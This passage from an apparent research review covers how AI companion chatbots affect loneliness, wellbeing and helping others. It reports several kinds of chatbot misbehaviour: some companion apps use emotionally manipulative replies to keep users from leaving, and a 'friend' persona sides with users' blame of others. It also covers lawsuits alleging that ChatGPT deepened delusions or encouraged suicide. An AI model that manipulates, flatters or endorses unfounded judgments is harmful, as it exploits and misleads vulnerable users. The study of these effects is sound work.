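Unlike Sam, which listened, the Flourish app encourages its users to act. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how they feel, talks with them for a few minutes and suggests an activity, such as taking a walk, writing in a journal, complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation. Cachia and colleagues gave the app to half of 486 students at three American colleges and put the others on a waiting list.

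After six weeks, students with the app had a more positive mood than the control group, by a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups but slightly faster among app users, whose sense of belonging also grew. Negative mood, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The social effects were small and only just reached significance. Because the researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, some of these effects could be due to chance.

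The trial can't establish that a chatbot reduces loneliness if it sends people to their friends, because students on the waiting list were given nothing to do. They knew they had missed out, while app users knew they were supposed to feel better. Sam might also have looked effective against a waiting list. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and another owns shares in it, which is a further reason to want an independent trial with a version of Sunnie that never mentions other people.

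Giving a compliment is a small prosocial act, so this trial could easily have measured prosocial behaviour by asking students how many compliments they had given or, better still, by asking their room-mates.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these participants, 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites for either two weeks or one day, and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

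The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and interacted in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. In daily surveys, they also reported interacting with more people, and the difference grew over the two weeks. They did not spend detectably less time working, and their general mood and wellbeing did not improve. In the trial with Sam, by contrast, students' mood improved but their loneliness did not.

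In about 8% of answers about social life, participants said they had turned to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. They mentioned more free time or fewer distractions in another 9% of answers. But in 42% they described little or no change, as one would expect from a small average effect.

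Displacement may therefore not require social presence. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken doesn't need to feel that anyone is there, and he may never notice that he used to ring his mother with such questions. If he asks ChatGPT often enough, he will talk to her less, even if the chatbot is as cold as Kirk's model at λ = −1. Trials that compare warm chatbots with cold ones would miss this effect, because both can answer the question.

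It would also explain why giving up AI changed people's social lives but adding a chatbot, in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, did not. Using Replika for ten minutes a day leaves someone's other habits alone, while going two weeks without any AI assistant affects dozens of small decisions about whom to ask. But the trial's small sample is an equally good explanation, since Guingrich and Graziano would probably have missed an effect as small as Zhao's.

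Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the reduction was unrelated to how many hours a day they had used it. If AI replaced human contact mainly by taking up time, people who used it for longer each day should have benefited most. The result fits better with a slow change in habits, in which people gradually stop thinking of their friends as a source of answers. But people reported their own hours, probably not very accurately, which would make a real link harder to find.

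The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. They could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with about $6 in the one-day group, and more of them stayed to the end (86% against 74%). If sociable people in the one-day group were the most likely to stop answering surveys, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of the two-week break. The estimates were similar after the researchers adjusted for dropout, but the adjustment can't correct for differences they didn't measure. Everyone had also agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily probably didn't take part.

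Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness persisted, at 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported using AI less than the others. Usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference, so it is unclear whether the group had kept up a new habit or only thought they had.

Zhao and colleagues measured social support but not help given to others. Their results suggest that AI could reduce helping without making anyone less kind, because when a participant asks ChatGPT for ideas instead of a colleague, the colleague loses a chance to help. The participant's own chances to help depend on whether her friends and colleagues still come to her, and most of them kept their chatbots during the trial. To measure this effect, researchers would therefore have to take AI away from a whole office or circle of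 friends, then count how often people asked one another for help and how often they got it.

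## Surveys and long-term studies of users

Most of the randomised trials asked ordinary people to talk to a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day. That is very different from spending two hours every evening with a character one invented a year ago, which researchers could hardly assign anyone to do. To learn about people who use chatbots this way, researchers have to find existing users and question them, preferably more than once.

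People who use companion chatbots choose to do so for their own reasons, so a single survey can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness, whereas neuroticism, the size of a user's social network and problematic use did. A survey like this can still miss a real effect. If lonely people use chatbots more and chatbots also make them less lonely, the two effects could cancel out and leave no link in the data.

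### How repeated surveys separate the two directions

Suppose researchers ask several hundred people in January, and again in May, how lonely they are on a scale from 1 to 7 and how many evenings a week they talk to a chatbot. The researchers can take people who were equally lonely in January and compare how lonely the heavier and lighter chatbot users are in May. They can also take people who used a chatbot equally often in January and compare how often the more and less lonely ones use it in May.

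| Same answer in January | Different answer in January | Average in May |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness of 4 | No evenings with a chatbot | Loneliness of 4.0 |
| Loneliness of 4 | Three evenings | Loneliness of 4.3 |
| One evening with a chatbot | Loneliness of 2 | 1.0 evenings |
| One evening with a chatbot | Loneliness of 5 | 1.6 evenings |

Frequent users became lonelier than non-users who had started out equally lonely, by 0.1 points for each evening of use. Lonely people also increased their use more than others did, by 0.2 evenings for each point of loneliness. Both can be true of the same people, and loneliness and chatbot use would then feed each other. In practice, researchers use everyone's answers and estimate the two effects by regression:

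later loneliness = constant + *s* × earlier loneliness + 0.1 × earlier use

later use = constant + *t* × earlier use + 0.2 × earlier loneliness

Here *s* and *t* describe how stable loneliness and use are from one survey to the next.

Even if chatbot use comes before an increase in loneliness, it may not be the cause. A woman whose marriage is failing may already be confiding in a chatbot in January and be much lonelier by May, after her husband has left. In a regression, her increased loneliness would look like an effect of the chatbot. Comparing each person with her own average removes the influence of lasting differences such as shyness, but not of events like this one.

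Imprecise answers can also make frequent users seem to have become lonelier even if the chatbot had no effect. If frequent users are lonelier as a group, those who rated their loneliness 4 in January are more likely than non-users who gave the same rating to have been having an unusually good week. By May, many of them will have drifted back to their normal level.

### A year of surveys in four countries

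In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Participants said how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used them this way, and average use hardly changed over the year.

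People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next. People whose use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later. These results fit a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result.

Whether chatbot use predicts greater loneliness depends on how loneliness is measured. Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation and found that isolation and chatbot use each predicted more of the other. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

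This has two possible explanations. The broader measure is more stable, so it may barely change in four months even when people do become somewhat lonelier. Or the single question may be less precise, and the apparent effect of chatbots may partly reflect people returning to their usual level of loneliness. Asking several questions about recent loneliness each time would give better evidence, because the measure would be precise and still sensitive to change.

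The results for life events also count slightly against the vicious circle. Participants who went through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not turn to chatbots more. If losing company drives people to chatbots, a breakup is one of the times it would be more likely to happen. Perhaps too few participants separated for the study to detect this, or perhaps long-standing loneliness matters more than a sudden loss.

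Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. In the trial where people gave up AI for two weeks, they became slightly less lonely. This makes it more believable that chatbots affect loneliness, although the participants mostly used AI for work. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger, since this pattern appeared on both of Folk and Dunn's measures.

### People who confide in Character.AI

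Most people in Folk and Dunn's sample did not use chatbots socially. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), a study led by Yutong Zhang at Stanford, instead covered 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, about half of them for more than a year. Of these users, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages.

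The survey measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. Users who said they used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than other users, apparently in points on a seven-point scale. The researchers adjusted this comparison for age, sex, relationship status, length of use and how intensively people used the chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason. Slightly over half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and these users also had lower well-being, by 0.32.

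The researchers measured disclosure by asking users how much they agreed with seven statements about sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots, such as that it is easier to disclose personal information to a chatbot. This measures how willing people feel to confide, which may differ from how much they reveal. The researchers also had a language model class the donated messages as containing high, low or no self-disclosure, but they used those labels to find out what people talked about. The result for well-being comes from the questionnaire.

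Willingness to confide was associated with lower well-being only among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship. Each additional standard deviation of willingness was associated with a well-being score about 0.30 lower in this group and 0.08 higher among everyone else. The 0.30 figure is based on only about 130 people, and the difference between the groups was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers identified companionship use from users' own descriptions.

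Confiding in a person usually goes with better well-being, but in this survey, confiding in Character.AI went with lower well-being. What users confided suggests that many already had low well-being before they started chatting. Among the conversations with high self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether confiding in the chatbot made users feel worse, better or no different.

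### Character.AI users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. The team recruited this sample and the disclosure study's sample from the same website, with the same entry requirements, so many people are probably in both. The two studies shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

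People tended to keep using chatbots and to use them in more personal ways. Those who used chatbots more intensively in the first survey used them more for companionship a year later (by 0.32 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity), even when the researchers allowed for how much they had used them for companionship at the start. People who begin with other uses, such as role-play, may therefore come to use chatbots for companionship. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots, and people who had used them mainly for companionship were no less likely to stop than anyone else.

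Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between earlier chatbot use and later well-being. However, people who were using chatbots intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being than their earlier answers would predict, by 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity. Since people who used chatbots heavily at first tended to continue, the researchers describe an indirect path from early use, through continued use, to lower well-being, with an estimated size of −0.03.

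They then tested whether less time with other people could explain the lower well-being. Participants estimated how long they had interacted with others in person on each day of the past week. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

| Chatbot use at the second survey | Link with time in person | Link between time in person and well-being | Indirect effect on well-being | Remaining direct link |
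|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Willingness to confide | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The indirect effects are statistically significant but tiny. For intensity, the effect is at most about 0.04 points on the seven-point well-being scale. Time with people accounts for only about three-tenths of the total link between chatbots and well-being, so the estimates don't support the claim in the paper's summary that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the link. The remaining direct links are each more than twice as large as the indirect effect, although they did not reach significance.

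The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey. A man who moved away for work in the tenth month might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, all because of the move. Adjusting for his well-being a year earlier wouldn't account for this, since he was fine then. The team also simulated chatbot use at points between the surveys, and the earlier the simulated use, the weaker its link with well-being. Recent use may matter more than older use, but a recent change in people's lives would produce the same pattern.

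Only 37% of the original participants returned, mainly because many had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences as far as they could. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 out of 7 between the surveys, but the two averages come from different sets of people, so the drop isn't evidence that Character.AI made people less satisfied.

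The team's two papers also report different results for heavy use. In the disclosure study, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being, but in the follow-up study, intensive use was associated with slightly lower well-being a year later. The intensity scale may explain the difference. Besides hours of use, it includes statements about being proud to tell people about one's chatbot and being sorry to lose it. Cheerful people may agree more readily with such statements, and the follow-up study partly corrects for this by controlling for earlier well-being.

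Public posts provide a check that doesn't depend on users' recall. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared Reddit users who had companion chatbots with users who did not. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes short-term comfort and a possible later withdrawal from human relationships. However, people who post about their companions may have unusually good or bad experiences, and they too chose to use the chatbots.

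### How attachments form and what users get from them

Averages for all users can hide people for whom a chatbot works well. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for differences among 467 American and British adults who talked to AI socially, averaging about five and a half hours a week. Three-quarters of them named a general-purpose assistant as their companion. The researchers used a statistical method to group people with similar answers into five profiles, ranging from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who had an intimate bond with it.

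Users in the closer profiles felt much more care, closeness and belonging, but the profiles differed only weakly in loneliness. That doesn't fit the idea that the most attached users are the loneliest, and it gives little support to the idea that a close bond with an AI cures loneliness. However, users were surveyed only once, so very lonely people may have formed the closest bonds and then become less lonely, reaching an average level by the time of the survey.

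Users could be intimate with the AI without believing that it could feel anything. This is a problem for carry-over theory, which holds that habits spread from chatbots to people because users attribute a mind to the chatbot. If the theory is right and users reported their beliefs accurately, some of the most devoted users should carry over very little. But users may treat a machine as having a mind without saying so, as in Banks's earlier experiment with the agents named Ray.

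Users who valued the AI for being effective and productive often felt close to it too. Someone who first uses it for help with a spreadsheet may later talk to it about her boss.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied how attachment formed over a shorter period. They surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on GPT-4.1, could draw on earlier conversations, and had few instructions beyond being a companion who should listen and keep its replies short. By the third week, participants' ratings of Study Bot had begun to approach their ratings of their own companions, and people who rated their own companion highly tended to rate Study Bot highly too.

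Much of the relationship may therefore come from the user. If a bland chatbot can come to resemble someone's chosen companion after three short meetings, the habit of confiding may matter more than a name and an invented life story. But only 84 participants completed the fourth week, and the average rating may have risen simply because those who disliked Study Bot had left.

Hwang and colleagues also tested 840 possible causal chains leading from how users saw their companion to how attached to it or dependent on it they became. All were significant except those that involved the tone of what users disclosed. So many were significant probably because people who love their companion rate it highly on almost everything. We can't tell from the survey which feature came first.

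Some users describe benefits that would extend to other people. Liu and colleagues sorted their 404 users into seven profiles and found that some gained social confidence while others risked becoming more isolated. In the Stanford disclosure study, users credited chatbots with emotional support and better moods, but also reported excessive use and social withdrawal, and some worried that chatbots had changed what they expected of human relationships. These accounts help identify possible effects, but a user who feels more confident may still have avoided a difficult conversation, and the studies did not collect accounts from the other people involved.

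The same gap affects claims that chatbots lead people to seek help. A long-term study could measure how many of the people who became more interested in therapy after the Stanford exercises later saw a therapist.

### Whether the isolated bear most of the risk

"How AI companions could deepen social inequality", a paper by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan in *Nature Human Behaviour* (September 2026), is about these differences between users. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the three Singapore researchers argue that people with strong family ties and friendships tend to use AI companions to supplement them, for example by rehearsing a difficult conversation, while isolated people are more likely to use a companion as a substitute. Isolated users may then lose social skills for lack of practice, which would widen the gap between them and well-connected people.

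The paper offers a framework and no new data. It calls the pattern "rich-get-richer", a phrase used earlier in internet research. According to SmarterArticles, Robert Kraut's team reported in 1998 that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the team returned to the same households, most of the harm had faded. In a second sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little. Kraut also co-wrote both Character.AI studies.

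There is decent evidence that isolated people rely more on companion chatbots. In the disclosure study, users with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 study led by Bethanie Maples, in which 90% of 1,006 students who used Replika reported loneliness. Thirty of those students said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide, so relying on a chatbot was evidently not always bad for lonely people.

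The evidence that companions harm isolated people more is much weaker. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* found that the link between companionship and low well-being was not significantly stronger among users with few close ties (difference 0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.28), though the interval is wide enough to allow a sizeable difference.

More intensive use, by contrast, was associated with higher well-being. Among users with an average number of close ties, well-being was 0.25 higher for each standard deviation increase in intensity. The increase was about 0.36 for users one standard deviation below that average and 0.14 for users one above it. So isolated people who used chatbots intensively had higher well-being than equally isolated people who used them lightly. Stanford HAI nevertheless states that intense use among people with small networks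 was correlated with poor well-being. People with small networks did have lower well-being overall, but the study's estimates are not evidence that intense use made this worse.

The researchers interpret the same data differently, suggesting that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. Having more close ties was associated with higher well-being for everyone, but less strongly among intensive users. If the researchers are right, people with many close ties would have the most to lose, which is nearly the reverse of the inequality argument. Since the survey took place only once, it can't establish either explanation.

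Inequality could still grow even if each hour with a companion chatbot did isolated people the same slight harm as everyone else, because the heaviest users would be harmed most. A good test would recruit people before they start using companions, record how many friends they have and how easily they talk to strangers, and follow them for several years. It would need to include really isolated people, who are less likely than students or paid survey-takers to join a study. To measure any loss of social skills, researchers would have to observe participants in conversation, because people tend to be poor judges of how they come across.

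### The missing questions about helping

These studies provide considerable evidence about how users feel and some about how often they see people, but almost none about whether they help anyone. The well-being scale in the Character.AI studies covers whether users have people who give them support and encouragement, but not whom they support. The question on time spent with people in person includes coworkers and classmates as well as friends and family, so it doesn't distinguish an hour in a work meeting from an hour looking after a neighbour's child.

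Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone gives time to an AI companion instead of a friend, the friend loses company and support too. They add that if enough people did this, it could weaken the trust and mutual help that communities depend on. They can't test this with their data because they surveyed only users, and only about the users' own lives.

Large household surveys in several countries already cover volunteering and caring for relatives, often with the same people year after year. Adding a question about chatbots would be much cheaper than starting a new study, and the sample would include people who have never used one. It would still be hard to tell whether chatbot use reduces volunteering or the reverse, because someone who has stopped volunteering has more free evenings to talk to a chatbot.

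## Audits and case reports on managing emotions with a chatbot

Surveys can record that someone felt worse after a year of confiding in a chatbot, but they rarely include what the chatbot wrote. Researchers who audit chatbots collect the replies, and several lawsuits depend on users' chat histories. Knowing how people calm each other down, and why this sometimes fails, helps in judging those replies.

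### How people calm each other, and what a chatbot lacks

In emotional co-regulation, two people influence each other's emotions. Suppose the woman whose friend cancelled their holiday rings her sister. She talks fast, her sister answers slowly, and after a while she slows down too. Her sister, in turn, gets cross with the friend, or upset at hearing her cry, and the woman may notice and reassure her. They keep adjusting to each other until both are calmer or one wants to stop.

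Warm support doesn't always help. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, draw on research into co-rumination, in which friends support each other warmly while repeatedly going over the same grievance, and end up more distressed. Many people don't get any warmth at all. Wang and Juan (2026), in *Expecting Empathy*, studied the top-ranked replies on three Reddit forums about careers, business and personal finance. When a post expressed distress but didn't ask for help with a decision, 61% of those replies contained no empathy. People go to these forums for practical advice, so this is a harsh baseline, but the alternative to a chatbot isn't always a patient listener.

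The sister's limits can be useful. At eleven o'clock she says they have been over this three times and she has work in the morning. The woman snaps at her, and the next day one of them apologises. The small row gives them both practice at making amends and some evidence that their relationship can survive an argument.

In a conversation with a chatbot, only the user is known to have feelings. Nautilus' *Your Chatbot "Friend" Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025) quotes Anat Perry, who accepts that a chatbot can express an understanding of someone's perspective and a wish to relieve their pain. She thinks it can't share the pain, because that comes from experience. Whether or not chatbots have feelings, the user doesn't have to look after one in return or make amends the next day. That may be the main attraction for someone who is ashamed of always complaining.

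An angry exchange can also last longer with a chatbot because it never gets tired. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If the user's messages get angrier and the replies match them, she reads her own anger back in slightly stronger words and then writes something angrier still. Two friends can get into the same loop, but one of them usually gets bored or hungry eventually and stops.

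### One venting conversation

Suppose the woman opens the app after all. She types that Jess has pulled out of Lisbon, that Jess only ever thinks about herself, and that she is sick of being the one who makes the effort.

The reply might begin by acknowledging that she had looked forward to the trip for months and that it makes sense to feel hurt. This calms her without taking a side, because it concerns only her feelings. Telling her "Nothing about the deposit has to be settled tonight" also calms her, by giving her less to deal with.

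The next sentence might be "Jess clearly doesn't value you." The chatbot can't know this, but the woman already suspected it, and now her suspicion looks like a fact. The sentence sounds as supportive as the others, and she may enjoy reading it more. If she replies with other times Jess let her down, and the chatbot calls this a toxic pattern, the conversation has gone from a cancelled holiday to a judgment of the whole friendship within three messages.

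Instead, the chatbot could ask whether Jess gave a reason. Later, it could suggest sending Jess a message in the morning, or ask who the woman would normally talk to about something like this. Someone who reads "Have you tried talking to her?" in the first line may feel brushed off, so the best time for these suggestions is probably after the woman has calmed down a little and before she starts repeating her complaints.

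### An audit of replies to Reddit posts

Chi and colleagues scored replies for roughly these features. They collected 178,858 posts by 14,040 Reddit users who had posted in both venting and advice forums. When venting, the same people used far more all-or-nothing language and sounded angrier than when asking for advice, when they were more tentative and used more prosocial language. So a chatbot that simply agrees with someone who is venting is probably agreeing with an exaggeration.

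The audit used about 3,000 of these posts. A chatbot answered each one three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

In the May 2026 version of the audit, GPT-5.3 wrote the replies, and each reply received two scores. The regulation score combined ratings for validating the user's emotions, calming them, and offering another way to see the situation. The escalation score combined ratings for agreeing with the user's moral judgements, treating unproven assumptions as fact, and intensifying the emotion. Separate scores can identify replies that both calm and inflame, which a single scale between the two would hide. GPT-5.3's replies scored higher on both measures when users vented than when they asked for advice, with a larger difference in regulation. GPT-5.3 initially scored its own replies, but Qwen3.8-Max, a model from another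 company, gave similar scores.

For a revision in September 2026, the researchers switched to GPT-5.6 and split the ratings into three scores. Two other models scored the replies. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the friend and therapist instructions changed the replies.

| Score | What raises it | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming, affirming the user's worth | +0.35 | +0.48 |
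| Reframe | Other interpretations, explaining the reaction, questioning the user's verdict | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | Agreeing about blame, treating assumptions as fact, intensifying emotion | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Venting again drew more comfort (0.58 standard deviations) and more endorsement (0.31) than requests for advice did. The "friend" was more comforting than the default chatbot but also more likely to take the user's side. It usually did so by agreeing, in a measured tone, with the user's account of what other people had meant and who was to blame. This is close to social sycophancy, and companion chatbots that present themselves as friends may be especially prone to it.

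Ninety-four American adults rated some of the replies, with about three people reading each one. Two clinically trained annotators had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, but a majority of the readers spotted only 18 of them. The readers also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful. A company that relies on users' ratings could therefore make its chatbot more one-sided without seeing any change in the scores. Endorsement is hard for experts to judge too. Agreement between the two annotators was only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

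The researchers did not measure whether anyone became calmer or angrier, and they scored only the first reply to each post, so no loop could develop. Endorsement can also be the right response, for example to someone whose partner hits her. None of the nine features they scored covers pointing the user towards another person, so a reply that suggested ringing Jess would get no credit for it, although the call might help the friendship more than any soothing would.

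### Goodbyes that keep users talking

Only the user ever needs to end a conversation with a chatbot, and some companion apps make this awkward. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each of six apps.

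Five of the apps sometimes tried to keep the user from leaving: PolyBuzz in 59% of goodbyes, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth, the wellness app Flourish, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting that the chatbot would suffer, demanding an answer to a question, and mentioning something the user would miss by leaving. Some characters described physically holding the user back.

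De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some companies exploit the moment when users say goodbye, but an audit of replies can't establish what a company intended. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover might beg the user to stay as part of the role-play. This explanation is less convincing for Replika, which offers a single supportive companion. Flourish's record suggests that companies can avoid such replies.

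Many users never see such a message because they close the app without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% of the conversations contained a goodbye. The share was higher in long conversations, so these tactics mostly reach the more engaged users.

To test whether the tactics prolong use, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

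| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| There is one more thing to tell you | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving already? | 0.98 | 43 |
| Please don't leave, I need you | 0.93 | 42 |

All five tactics kept people talking, but even the most effective one did so for little more than a minute and a half. Many participants stayed only to be polite, and in 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant had repeated that they were leaving.

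The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation itself, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation while the other replies invite an answer. A harmless question about the user's plans for the evening might also have produced an extra message or two, but the researchers didn't test one.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising one more thing, and anger led people to send short, indignant replies to the other messages. Guilt explained none of the effects, and pleading was the least effective tactic. This counts against De Freitas's later argument that companions keep people talking by appealing to their urge to give care, at least among people who have known the companion for only 15 minutes. People who have talked to a companion every night for a year may feel guiltier. A further experiment found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of earlier conversation,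 but it tested only the promise of one more thing.

In the final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Average ratings were 70 out of 100 for pleading and 74 for grabbing, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the promise of one more thing. The tactic that works best therefore also puts users off least, so companies have little commercial reason to drop it.

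### Dependence, and grief when a chatbot changes

Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 online posts about teenagers' over-reliance on chatbots. Researchers found all six components of behavioural addiction in the posts, including withdrawal, escalating use and relapse after trying to stop. They found these across the whole set of posts, which doesn't show that any one teenager had all six.

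Chatbot design may contribute to problematic use. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) summarises research by Karen Shen, who compares chatbots to a genie that immediately grants almost any request. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study of Replika users in which loneliness, trust and seeing the chatbot as a person were associated with problematic use, though the association doesn't show that any of them caused it.

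Dependence is most visible when a company changes the product. De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts from before and after each of two changes, when Replika removed erotic role-play and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes made users angry. Replika's also brought more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. People who had described their chatbot as a partner were more likely to long for the old version. The same researchers also asked Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only a pet more than their companion.

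Smaller changes can do this too. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes interviews with 25 users in Norway. Updates and glitches damaged their trust and made the chatbot seem like someone else. Friends also change, but a company can alter a chatbot overnight. The users' distress resembles what Kirk and colleagues measured at the end of their trial, except that the chatbot is still available under the same name.

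Chatbots can be hard to make safer because users may be attached to the behaviour that needs to be removed. According to Nautilus, OpenAI made ChatGPT less effusively agreeable in 2025, then let it act like a friend again after users complained that it sounded like a robot.

### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

Agreement is most dangerous when the user's beliefs are delusional. A chatbot that says "Jess clearly doesn't value you" presents a guess as fact, and the same habit could confirm a man's belief that his neighbours are poisoning him. *When the market asks no price* lists four ways, proposed by Østergaard, in which a chatbot might worsen mania: by reinforcing an elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, encouraging ever more activity and cutting into sleep. All four are plausible, but they are hypotheses. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports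 a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

A chat history can show what a chatbot wrote to someone, but hardly ever what would have happened without it. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, rising to almost half among those in severe distress. With so many vulnerable users, some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Some Replika users in the 2024 student survey reported that the chatbot helped them stop thinking about suicide, and people helped in this way have no reason to sue. Lawsuits therefore don't show how often chatbots cause or prevent deaths.

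The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16. His family sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use that technology for conversations about self-harm.

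OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the court, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy. It said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

Both sides agree that he died by suicide and that he had discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. They disagree about whether its replies contributed to his death and whether OpenAI should have designed it to behave differently. Both sides' factual claims could all be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still write something harmful.

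A San Francisco judge has grouped the Raine case with similar ones so that one court can handle their shared issues. This grouping does not decide whether any of the allegations are true. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives details of eight, taken from the plaintiffs' own motion. Five of those eight are wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026.

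Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit by his estate concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit proceed without waiting for the state one. He decided only that the state proceedings might not settle everything in the federal case.

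More families have since gone to court. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another suit, by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

### Whether these bonds amount to attachment or addiction

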